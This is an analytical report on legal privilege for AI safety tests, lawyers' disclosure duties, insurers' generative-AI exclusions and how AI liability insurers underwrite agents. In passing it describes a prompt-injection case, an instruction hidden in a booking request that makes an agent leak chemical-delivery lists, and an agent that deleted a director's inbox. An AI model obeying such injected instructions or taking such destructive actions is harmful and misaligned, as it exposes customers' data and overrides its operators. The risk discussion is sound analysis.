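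*Heppner and Gilbarco*, an article by the law firm Perkins Coie, contrasts the ruling with a Michigan case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The Michigan court let a plaintiff without a lawyer keep work-product protection after using AI, reasoning that AI programs are "tools, not persons". Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), writing in Lawfare, agree with Rakoff's result but think his reasoning is too broad. They worry that it would also deny privilege to a defendant who used an AI translator.

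The ruling makes some of what companies know easier to obtain in a lawsuit. An engineer who asks a public chatbot whether a test result means the product is unsafe may create a record that a plaintiff can get. If she pastes in a report written for the company's lawyer, the company may also lose its privilege over the report. Lawyers will probably respond by moving such discussions into tools they control, much as they tightened control of investigations after Capital One.

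### Would companies test less without privilege?

The usual defense of privilege is that people speak candidly only when they feel safe. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court reasoned that a company's lawyers need honest information from its employees, and that privilege leaves an opponent no worse off than if the employees had never spoken to the lawyers. The same argument applies to AI tests, because a company can fix a problem described in a secret report but not one it never looked for. A firm may look less if looking creates evidence against it, as Arlen argued about misconduct, and Eichen and colleagues observe that thorough red teaming leaves a long paper trail.

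The cybersecurity study partly tests this argument, because privilege rarely covers security checks made before an attack. Most interviewees thought companies ran these checks anyway, since the benefits far outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers worried that the lack of protection discouraged clients from running them. Others softened the findings, and one told the testers to leave a terrible assessment in draft form. Weak protection seems to have made reports milder more often than it prevented checks.

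But the finding about cybersecurity may not hold for catastrophic AI risk. A company that gets hacked is a victim of the attack, so it protects itself by looking for weaknesses. If a developer's model helps somebody make a weapon, most of the victims will be strangers. The developer has less to gain from looking, so fear of creating evidence could have more influence on whether it looks.

Better evidence would come from comparing how many tests similar companies with stronger and weaker protection ran, how many serious problems they found and how many they fixed. This comparison is possible in principle because US courts apply different standards and rulings such as Capital One quickly change lawyers' expectations. It would support the defenders of privilege if companies with stronger protection tested more and fixed more, and the critics if those companies tested just as much but fewer people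 saw the results and fewer problems got fixed. Companies keep these numbers confidential, so a regulator or insurer would probably have to collect them.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the secrecy of investigations after a cyberattack, whether or not a lawyer runs them. Companies could share the results with insurers, auditors and regulators without losing that protection. In return, companies would have to disclose standardized facts about the attack. The protection would not cover tests made before an attack.

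### When can a lawyer warn someone?

Privilege limits what a court can force a company to reveal. A lawyer also has a broader duty of confidentiality, which stops her from volunteering almost anything she learns while representing a client. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which individual states adapt into binding rules. Rule 1.6 allows but does not require a lawyer to reveal what she reasonably believes necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Illinois and some other states require disclosure in such cases.

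According to the official comment on the rule, a "present and substantial threat" of later harm is enough to permit disclosure, as when a client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. If the trucking company's lawyer knew that leaking tankers passed the school every day and management refused to stop them, she could probably warn the authorities.

This wording fits uncertain AI risks poorly. Suppose a developer's scientists estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that releasing a model will lead to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, far more than a leaking tanker would cause. But there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies, so death is hardly "reasonably certain". The lawyer could argue that a small chance of so many deaths is a "substantial threat", but she would risk her license on that interpretation, and the company's own scientists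 might disagree about the estimate. She would have a much stronger case if logs showed that the model was already helping a particular user make nerve gas.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has a narrower exception. A lawyer there may reveal a client's confidences only to prevent a criminal act that she reasonably believes is likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. This might cover a terrorist's use of a model, but it probably would not cover an accident or a model that escapes its developer's control unless somebody was also committing a crime.

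Lawyers have a firmer duty to raise problems inside the company. Under Model Rule 1.13, a lawyer who knows that someone at the company is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must normally take the matter to higher management, and to the board if necessary. SB 53 widens this duty somewhat, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework now also breaks the law. But the injury must be to the company, and SB 53's fines are small for a large developer, so the lawyer would have to point to possible lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation.

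A lawful decision to release a dangerous AI model would not normally trigger the duty. If the board itself insists on clearly breaking the law, the model rule sometimes lets the lawyer report this outside the company to prevent substantial injury to it, but California's version does not.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Mandatory incident reports reduce the lawyer's control because the event itself triggers the duty to report, regardless of who investigated it. But SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short, plain description. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure calls for more detail, including a description of the weaknesses exploited and the defenses in place, where applicable. It also provides that reporting does not waive privilege. Without that guarantee, a lawyer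 has good reason to keep the report short, since courts disagree about whether private plaintiffs can obtain privileged material that a company has given to a regulator.

Schwarcz and colleagues point out that even a detailed reporting duty is limited by what the company chooses to investigate, since nobody can later recover data it never collected. One regulator they interviewed had mostly stopped asking whether a written report existed, because the answer was usually no.

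Whistleblower protection may do more to get around privilege. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees working on critical safety risks who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. This is easier to meet than the lawyer's standard of "reasonably certain death", so an engineer who ran a test may be free to warn the state even when the lawyer who requested it is not.

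However, the protection covers employees, not outside testers hired through a law firm. Even an employee might not be protected if she handed over a report written for the company's lawyers, because the privilege belongs to the company. She would be safer describing what she saw the model do.

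## Which AI losses do insurers now refuse to cover?

Insurers designed most business policies without AI in mind. The most familiar is commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures somebody, damages their property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel. If the trucking company's agent had sent a customer dangerous instructions in 2024, the insurer would probably have had to pay, because the policy gave it no grounds to refuse. Coverage of AI losses under a policy that neither names nor excludes AI is called silent coverage.

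### Why insurers want to end silent coverage

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares AI losses to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers realized that their ordinary policies were covering hacks and data breaches they had never priced. Insurers then added exclusions (policy wording that removes a kind of loss from cover) and sold separate cyber policies.

Insurers have again collected no premium for these losses, and they have little history to base one on. They also worry about accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods before anyone noticed. That one mistake would lead to thousands of identical claims.

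So far, insurers seem to be acting more on losses they expect than on losses they have paid. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In a survey by Gallagher, another broker, one in five insurance professionals reported that their clients had already suffered AI-linked losses (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *Silent AI risks finally make some noise*). But a respondent with 200 clients could answer yes because of only one of them.

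AI-related lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Most AI lawsuits so far have been about matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors, not physical injury.

### How an exclusion reaches a policy

American insurers often use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that about 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms, so one new form can change coverage across the country.

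Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* describes how the company asks panels of participating insurers to comment on draft forms. The insurers who will use the wording therefore help shape it. Verisk then submits the forms to state regulators, and it made about 2,000 filings of all kinds in 2025.

An insurer that wants to use a form usually makes its own filing in each state. Some states let it treat the form as approved if the regulator doesn't object within a set time. An underwriter can then attach the form to a customer's policy as an endorsement, a page that changes the standard terms. This normally happens at renewal, so a company can lose cover from one year to the next while its premium and policy limit stay the same.

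### What the new wording removes

ISO published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers could choose to add the three for general liability to their policies from January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, reprints the definition that all three use. It covers any system that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", such as writing, pictures, sound or software. The trucking company's AI agent would meet this definition if it runs on a language model. A program that only predicts arrival times might not, though an insurer could argue that a prediction is a response.

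The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Personal and advertising injury includes libel and some copyright claims. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so it would apply to a dispute like Wolf River Electric's with Google but not to a claim for bodily injury. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies that cover harm from a company's products or finished work, and removes their cover for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI.

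In 2025 W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote an AI exclusion it called "absolute" for three kinds of policy: directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders; professional liability, which covers bad work or advice; and fiduciary liability, which covers mismanaged employee benefit plans. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth in the National Law Review, reprints the full text. The exclusion applies to claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity", even if the policyholder used none. If a fraudster's AI-generated fake video fooled the finance department and shareholders sued over the loss, Berkley could refuse to pay. The exclusion also bars claims over promises made by a chatbot, inadequate AI training, statements about AI to investors and violations of AI laws.

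Berkley's definition of AI is broader than ISO's. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, on Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog for companies that buy insurance, points out that many businesses have used such systems for years. Read literally, the definition would include a bank's credit-scoring software.

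Cyber insurers have been less restrictive. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now. Some insurers add a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss within the policy. Life Insurance International, summarizing the Financial Times, reports that under a $5 million policy QBE would pay only about $250,000 for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language model to use it without paying. Beazley had drafted a limit on AI-related regulatory losses but had not yet added it to any active policy.

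Brokers and lawyers for policyholders worried that insurers would extend these caps to other AI losses. QBE replied that it was "not retreating" and that an ordinary cyber incident caused by AI would still have full cover. Assured (2026), a broker, also defends the caps, because most cyber policies never expressly covered LLMjacking. A guaranteed $250,000 may be worth more than an uncertain claim to $5 million, but a company that would have won the larger claim is worse off under the cap.

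### One accident and two lawsuits

Suppose the trucking company is publicly traded and delivers drums of solvent to a small customer. The customer asks the company's AI agent how to store them. The agent replies that any dry room will do, so he puts them beside a heater and is burned in the fire that follows. He sues, the share price falls, and shareholders sue the directors because the company had told investors that its AI handled dangerous cargo safely.

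| Wording | Kind of policy | Customer's claim for his burns | Shareholders' claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Probably loses cover | No effect, since general liability does not pay for investors' losses |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Keeps cover, because burns are bodily injury | No effect |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and finished-work policy | Loses cover if this policy would have paid | No effect |
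| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional, fiduciary | No effect on general liability, but removes a professional liability claim over the bad advice | Loses cover |
| QBE's LLMjacking cap | Cyber | No effect | No effect |

A company with both CG 40 47 and Berkley's exclusion would probably have to pay for both lawsuits itself. A company with only CG 40 48 would have cover for the burns, and probably for the shareholders' claim too if its directors' policy did not mention AI. Its cyber policy might not help in either case. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* advises companies to check whether their policy wording applies to losses caused by their own AI without an attacker.

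The customer's lawyer can change the result by adding allegations that have nothing to do with AI, such as a missing warning label on the drums. According to Policyholder Pulse, an insurer generally has to defend the whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. The customer has a reason to do this, because an insurer is more likely than a small trucking company to have the money to pay him.

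### The fight over "arising out of"

In the example, the agent itself gave the bad instruction. Insurers and policyholders will find it harder to agree on whether a loss is covered when AI played a smaller part. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes a structural failure caused partly by an error in an AI-assisted drawing. Even if staff had reviewed and approved the drawing, the insurer could argue that the loss arose out of generative AI.

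Older, non-AI cases support this argument. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) explains that courts read "arising out of" broadly and require only a causal connection. New York's highest court took this approach when it ruled for an insurer in a dispute described in Barclay Damon's *The Court of Appeals Construes Arising out of Exclusion in Liability Policy* (2012).

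But courts disagree about how closely a loss must be tied to excluded conduct for an exclusion to apply. Some ask only whether the injury would have happened "but for" that conduct. Ahmad, in *Cosby's Coverage Dispute Has Ramifications for Many Policyholders*, describes a court that rejected this test as too broad. The comedian Bill Cosby's policy excluded sexual misconduct, but the court found that he was still covered for defamation claims. By the same reasoning, an AI exclusion might not apply to a loss if AI was only a distant cause.

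Policyholders have other arguments, because courts usually read exclusions narrowly and often refuse to let an exclusion "swallow" the cover a customer paid for. Policyholder Pulse expects the second argument to help companies whose main business depends on AI, and the argument should grow stronger as other companies use AI for more of their work. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argues that for many existing risks it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of a loss. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad. But Chubb, an insurer that has filed for AI exclusions, also predicts in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims for fraud, bad advice or injury.

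The new exclusions may help policyholders claim for older losses. If an insurer added an AI exclusion in 2026, a policyholder can argue that the insurer needed it because the policyholder's 2023 policy covered AI. This argument works only for policies that cover the earlier harm, so it would not help the burned customer.

By July 2026, no court had issued a leading decision interpreting the new AI exclusions, according to Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal. In December, Lyons still described the disputes as "coming". McMullin expects some of the first cases to involve directors' and professional liability insurance, the policies Berkley wrote its exclusion for.

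A company can also lose cover when its policy has no AI exclusion. Families and others sued Meta over harm to young users. Husch Blackwell's *Insurers not obligated to defend Meta in youth social media lawsuits* reports that a Delaware court ruled for the insurers because the complaints alleged that Meta had deliberately designed its products to hold people's attention, not that the harm was an accident. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance coverage for emerging AI and social media liabilities* questions this reasoning because manufacturers design every product intentionally. If other courts follow the Delaware ruling, a frontier developer could have trouble insuring harm that results from how it chose to train a chatbot.

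### How far the exclusions have spread

In the best available count, Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025 (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Of these, 2,369 were already in force, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February. The number of insurers is much smaller, because an insurer that files one form in 49 states probably accounts for 49 records.

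*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) names Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed by April to use ISO's forms or their own equivalents. The headline is misleading because the figure behind it counts filings, not policies. A form "in force" is one an insurer may use. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls such a filing a "back-pocket tool" that the insurer may keep for its riskiest customers or never use.

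Nobody has published a count of policies that contain the exclusions. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith had forecast that 95% of insurers would "immediately employ" them, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance and gains customers when other insurers exclude AI. His forecast looks wrong so far. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market still split over coverage, with no clear standard.

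State regulators have done little to slow the filings. Insuraviews, a company that sells data on insurance filings, found that regulators had approved over 41% of the AI exclusions it reviewed in early 2026 and rejected less than 1%. Most of the others were presumably still pending. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reported that regulators approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Regulators' reasons for rejecting exclusions included overly broad wording, missing definitions and conflicts with new state AI laws.

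Insuraviews also found that about 40% of the AI exclusions insurers had filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once an ordinary policy reaches its limit. Suppose the trucking company has $1 million of general liability insurance and a $10 million umbrella policy, and a court orders it to pay the burned customer $6 million. If only the umbrella policy excludes AI, the general liability insurer pays $1 million and the company owes the other $5 million. The company would still be covered for AI accidents that cost up to $1 million.

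### Do exclusions make companies more careful?

In theory, insurance exclusions could make companies more careful with AI, because companies can become careless about accidents their insurers will pay for. If a trucking company's managers know about the CG 40 47 exclusion, they may decide that a person, rather than an AI, should answer every question about chemicals. The effect is weaker if the company has too few assets to pay a court judgment.

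There is little evidence that companies have responded this way, and most of it is advice. *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, from the law firm Jones Day, tells policyholders to find out how their businesses use AI before they renew their policies. Chubb tells buyers to document who is responsible for AI and to check their vendors. A company that follows this advice may discover an AI agent its managers had forgotten, but it can also complete the paperwork, negotiate better policy wording and leave the agent unchanged.

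The exclusions also do little to reward care. CG 40 47 applies whether or not a person checked the AI's work, as Gallagher's example of the approved drawing shows. Under Berkley's wording, a company with excellent AI procedures loses the same cover as a company with none. Lam defends exclusions by arguing that without them an underwriter might "just walk away from the risk". That would leave the company without insurance for its other accidents too. But an insurer that excludes AI losses gives up most of its influence over the agent, and it has less reason to ask how the agent works because it no longer expects to pay for the agent's mistakes.

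Some policy wording gives companies a reason to take care. aicentral's *The coverage gap* describes a QBE endorsement that covers fines under the EU AI Act only if the policyholder can show that it complied with the act's governance rules. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan summarize a report on professional liability insurance, which found that an underwriter may cover a person's failure to catch a language model's error, but not a fault in the firm's own systems. A firm with such a policy would have a reason to keep a human reviewer. Insuraviews' staff predict that more insurers will restore cover for AI that customers disclose and can audit.

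### Do companies buy other cover or go without?

An exclusion might instead send companies to insurers that sell affirmative cover, which expressly names AI losses. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found that companies tend to report more interest in insurance if they use generative AI heavily or have already had a serious incident. But interested companies may not buy it, and those that wait for an incident bear the first loss themselves. Fenwick describes the new AI products as early and not yet widely adopted. Rosanes notes that businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber losses, but that contractors who lose AI cover cannot buy a replacement from insurers in the state-regulated "admitted" market.

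Many companies may be uninsured for AI losses without knowing it. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), believes that most companies have not bought AI policies and that many have lost the AI cover they had. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) warns brokers that most of their clients have not checked whether they are covered for AI. Neither claim is independent evidence, because Kenneally's company sells underwriters data for pricing AI risk and Lucas's article features Testudo.

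Still, a company could easily miss the change. Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover by changing definitions and base forms, without adding a labelled AI exclusion, and that customers may find out only when they make a claim. Gallagher adds that project owners often assume a contractor's standard policy covers injuries broadly. A contractor can therefore appear to meet its contract's insurance terms but have no cover for an AI-related accident, and the people injured might discover this only after they win in court.

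Large companies are more likely to notice an exclusion and get it removed. A frontier developer or a national retailer has brokers and lawyers to read every endorsement, while the owner of a trucking company with 40 employees may check only the premium before signing. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, say that policyholders can negotiate terms at renewal, but that success depends partly on how important the customer is to the insurer. Both are lawyers at Haynes Boone, which sells help with such negotiations.

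## What do insurers that cover AI ask for in return?

A company that has lost AI cover from its ordinary policies can look for affirmative cover instead. An insurer that sells this cover expects to pay for the AI's mistakes, so it has a reason to find out how the AI works and insist on changes.

### Who sells AI cover, and who buys it?

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has covered AI errors since 2018. It now offers a version of this cover through Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, according to the Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. Armilla and Testudo are startups that write policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. Armilla also assesses AI models for safety, according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium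 and QBE* shows that QBE, which caps LLMjacking losses in its own cyber policies, helps fund Testudo's separate AI cover.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) maintains a standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for companies that meet it. Fortune (2025) lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among AIUC's investors, and AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company to get insurance for such agents based on AIUC-1.

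*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how insurers could underwrite AI agents. Cristian Trout works for AIUC, and his co-authors include employees of QBE, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim. Most of the report recommends practices rather than documenting them. It puts the highest limit on any standalone AI policy at $50 million, citing AIUC, Armilla and Munich Re together.

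| Seller | What triggers payment | Largest published limit | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | The AI misses an agreed accuracy target, or its errors cause the buyer a loss or a lawsuit | €15 million, through Mosaic | AI vendors, such as a company that values luxury goods, and deployers |
| Armilla | The AI fails to perform as intended, for example by stating something false, and damages follow | $25 million or more | AI vendors and deployers |
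| Testudo | Somebody outside the company makes a claim over what its generative AI produced | $9.25 million | Deployers |
| AIUC | An agent gives a customer wrong information, among other failures | At most $50 million, going by Trout and colleagues | AI vendors, such as ElevenLabs |

Larger carriers have mostly added AI wording to policies they already sell, often with a sublimit. Trout and colleagues cite AXA XL and Coalition, which added it to cyber policies. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September. *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes a policy the trucking company might prefer, for smaller businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf.

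None of the customers these sellers name is a frontier developer. ElevenLabs builds AI products, but not the most capable general-purpose models. Munich Re describes its *aiSure* cover as suited to "high frequency, low severity" events, which fairly describes the whole market. Trout and colleagues also concentrate on companies that build on or use frontier models, because there are enough of these for an insurer to spread its losses. Even for these companies, current coverage limits are ten to a hundred times too low for the largest deployments, according to the report.

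### What does the application ask?

Mosaic won't insure a model without historical data that compares its predictions with what happened. The buyer might guarantee that its software values a house within 10% of the sale price, or catches 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic writes that figure into the policy and pays if the model falls short. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a similar process. The insurer looks for weaknesses in how the customer built and updates the model, then uses past performance to estimate how often the model will underperform.

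This works well for a narrow task. If the trucking company's software has predicted arrival times to within 15 minutes on 96% of trips for two years, an insurer can estimate the chance that its accuracy will fall below a promised 95%. But the company's AI agent quotes prices, answers questions and reroutes trucks. Nobody has a list of correct answers to compare its work with.

For agents, Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the system deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how much a person oversees it. They also suggest asking who manages the company's AI risk and whether that person understands the safeguards. One test is the "rule of two", which holds that an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The trucking company's agent has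 all three, since it reads messages from strangers, sees other customers' shipments and changes routes. A criminal could hide an instruction in a booking request and get the agent to send back a list of chemical deliveries.

These are proposed questions. Trout and colleagues recommend that industry bodies draft a standard form, so insurers presumably don't share one yet. They also warn that applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, whether through misunderstanding or on purpose.

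### Why are past claims a poor guide?

Car insurers can rely on data from millions of past accidents because drivers change little from one year to the next, but AI agents change faster. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, or grows about eightfold in a year. Claims data can take a year or more to reach underwriters, and by then a company may have replaced a chatbot that answered questions with an agent that moves money.

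Past data can lead insurers to overestimate how often AI incidents will happen and underestimate how serious they will be. AIUC estimates that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. An insurer that charged by usage, based on the 2023 incident rate, would have expected about five times as many incidents in 2025 as occurred. But the worst incidents became more serious, from a refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot to lawsuits over deaths. Trout and colleagues admit that the data behind the estimate are noisy and cover a short period.

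A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe two causes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a company trains its arrival-time software on summer traffic and then uses it in snow. In concept drift, the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes, as when a city lowers its speed limits and the same routes take longer.

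### Can test scores take their place?

Trout and colleagues propose to estimate the frequency of losses from performance evaluations, which measure how often a system fails under realistic conditions. They would use red teaming to find out how bad a failure could be. Both methods examine the system the customer uses now, with its own safeguards. Testing that specific system matters because similar models can behave very differently. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted texts from comparable frontier models, with widely varying results, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed.

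ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories before it got its policy. Its announcement gives no failure rate. Even if the agents had passed every test and the tests had been a random sample of real calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,900 calls, at 95% confidence. The tests weren't a random sample, though, because AIUC modeled them on known AI failures and designed them as attacks. They may be good at finding weaknesses, but they don't measure how often an ordinary call goes wrong.

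Red teaming can only show that a loss could be at least as bad as the worst one the testers caused. Trout and colleagues believe it can put an upper bound on the severity of a loss, but a cleverer attacker might do more damage than the testers did.

To show that scores predict claims, an insurer would have to record each customer's score before the policy starts and then count claims per unit of use. The scores would need to predict claims better than the customer's industry and size do, and to keep doing so after customers moved to newer models. The insurer would also have to cover some companies with poor scores, since it learns nothing about the claims of companies it turns away. It would need many policies, because if 200 customers made 20 claims in a year, a split of 12 from the lower-scoring half and 8 from the higher-scoring half could easily be luck.

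Nobody appears to have shown this for AI agents. Trout and colleagues list "which evaluation methods are most predictive" among the things insurers will learn from early audits. Munich Re is better placed with its accuracy guarantees, because the test measures what triggers payment. Dennis Bertram, who runs AI underwriting at Mosaic, told The Royal Gazette that this kind of cover already has claims experience, but the article gives no figures.

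Testudo instead starts from lawsuits, using a platform that, according to Reinsurance News, tracks AI litigation, regulation and incidents. Lawsuits show which failures people sue over, whereas many failed tests would never lead to a claim. But lawsuits lag behind the failures, so they have much the same weakness as old claims data.

### Which safeguards must a customer have?

The clearest known requirement is AIUC's. A vendor has to earn AIUC-1 certification to get the insurance, and Kvist describes the standard as requiring guardrails that would prevent real incidents. ElevenLabs gives one example, though both it and AIUC benefit from the story. A customer built a voice agent to handle property inquiries, and testing led to changes that made the agent more secure before it was certified four weeks later.

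Insurers can't simply reuse the safeguards they require for cyber policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents, mostly from 2025, and told Hinton that no standard cyber control would have helped in about 92% of them. For example, a second login step verifies who is using the agent but doesn't check whether the agent's advice about solvents is right. Kenneally classified the incidents herself, and others might classify some differently.

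Trout and colleagues propose controls that fit agents better, such as filters on inputs and outputs, a way to return to an earlier version, and rules for handing a decision to a person. They suggest that underwriters ask how often staff override the agent. If the trucking company's dispatcher has approved 10,000 quotes in a row, he is probably not reading them. In a recommendation not yet adopted, the report calls for reinsurers, which insure insurers, to demand minimum controls across the market so that a customer couldn't escape them by switching insurer.

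### How much would the trucking company pay?

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula for the price:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Exposure is how much the company uses the AI. The system and sector terms raise the price for riskier uses and lower it for safer ones. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for accumulation risk, which arises here partly because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

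Here is an example with invented numbers. The trucking company's agent takes 200,000 bookings a year. In tests it makes a serious mistake once in 5,000 bookings, which implies 40 mistakes a year. If one mistake in 20 leads to a claim, the insurer can expect two claims a year, averaging $20,000 each. There is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a chemical spill that does $100 million of damage, but the policy limit is $10 million. The sector term is 1, and the company gets 25% off for a safeguard it has tested.

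| Step | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 2 × $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Large spill, up to the policy limit | add $10 million ÷ 1,000 | $50,000 |
| Accumulation loading of 20% | × 1.2 | $60,000 |
| Insurer's costs and profit, 25% of the premium | ÷ 0.75 | $80,000 |
| Discount for the tested safeguard | × 0.75 | $60,000 |

The 20% loading is a guess, as a real insurer's would be. Trout and colleagues call accumulation the most uncertain part of the price, though they think the risk is low or manageable for now. An insurer that worried about it more and used a 100% loading would charge about $133,000 before the discount. Its view of accumulation would then affect the price more than anything the trucking company did.

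### Is the discount large enough to change behavior?

Suppose the safeguard is a dispatcher who reviews the agent's riskiest bookings, costs $60,000 a year and halves both kinds of loss. Counting the whole $100 million spill, the expected harm to everyone is $140,000 a year, so the dispatcher prevents $70,000 of harm and is worth hiring. But the discount saves the company only $20,000. Even if the insurer passed on its full saving by halving the premium, the company would save only $40,000. It would probably not hire the dispatcher unless it also had a lot of its own money at stake.

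A software rule that keeps chemical loads away from schools might cost $10,000 and earn the same discount, so the company would buy it. Discounts of this size can therefore pay for cheap safeguards but often not for extra staff. They also do little to reward preventing losses above the policy limit.

Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% according to engineers' safety reports. Trout and colleagues recommend similar differences for AI but give no example of an AI insurer that offers them. According to Why You Should Join, a recruiting newsletter and so a weak source, AIUC bases the price of its insurance on its audit, but the newsletter doesn't say how much a better result lowers the premium.

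The chance to win a customer may give an AI vendor more reason to add safeguards than a discount on its premium. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that small AI vendors need insurance to win contracts with large companies, and need safeguards to get insurance. All three worked for AIUC or advised it, and they name no vendor that lost a contract because it lacked cover. Still, the argument is plausible, because a vendor would install a $60,000 safeguard to win a $2 million contract even if its premium stayed the same. The trucking company would feel this pressure only if its own customers started asking for AI insurance.

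### What happens after the policy starts?

A customer can change its AI the day after the underwriter approves it. Mosaic therefore compares the model's predictions with real outcomes during the policy. AIUC requires new technical tests at least every quarter, according to Why You Should Join. If the trucking company replaced the model behind its agent just after a test, it could still run an untested system for almost three months.

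Trout and colleagues want insurers to get continuous data from frontier developers and cloud companies. The data could show which model a customer uses, whether its safety filters are on, and how often its agent takes actions such as moving money. An insurer might notice, for example, that a customer service agent had begun to give financial advice. Frontier developers would then help police their customers without being insured themselves. Insurance Business's *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million to insure the gap* (2026) describes a more direct plan from Harbor, a San Francisco startup that intends to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk.

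Claims are simple to assess when a policy guarantees 95% accuracy and the model reaches 91%, but harder when an AI agent has taken a long series of actions. James Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, gives the example of OpenClaw, an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI lab. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. A company may also have to work out which policy should pay. Armilla and Chaucer, an insurer that backs it, sell AI and cyber policies together, with rules agreed in advance for dividing a loss between the two policies.

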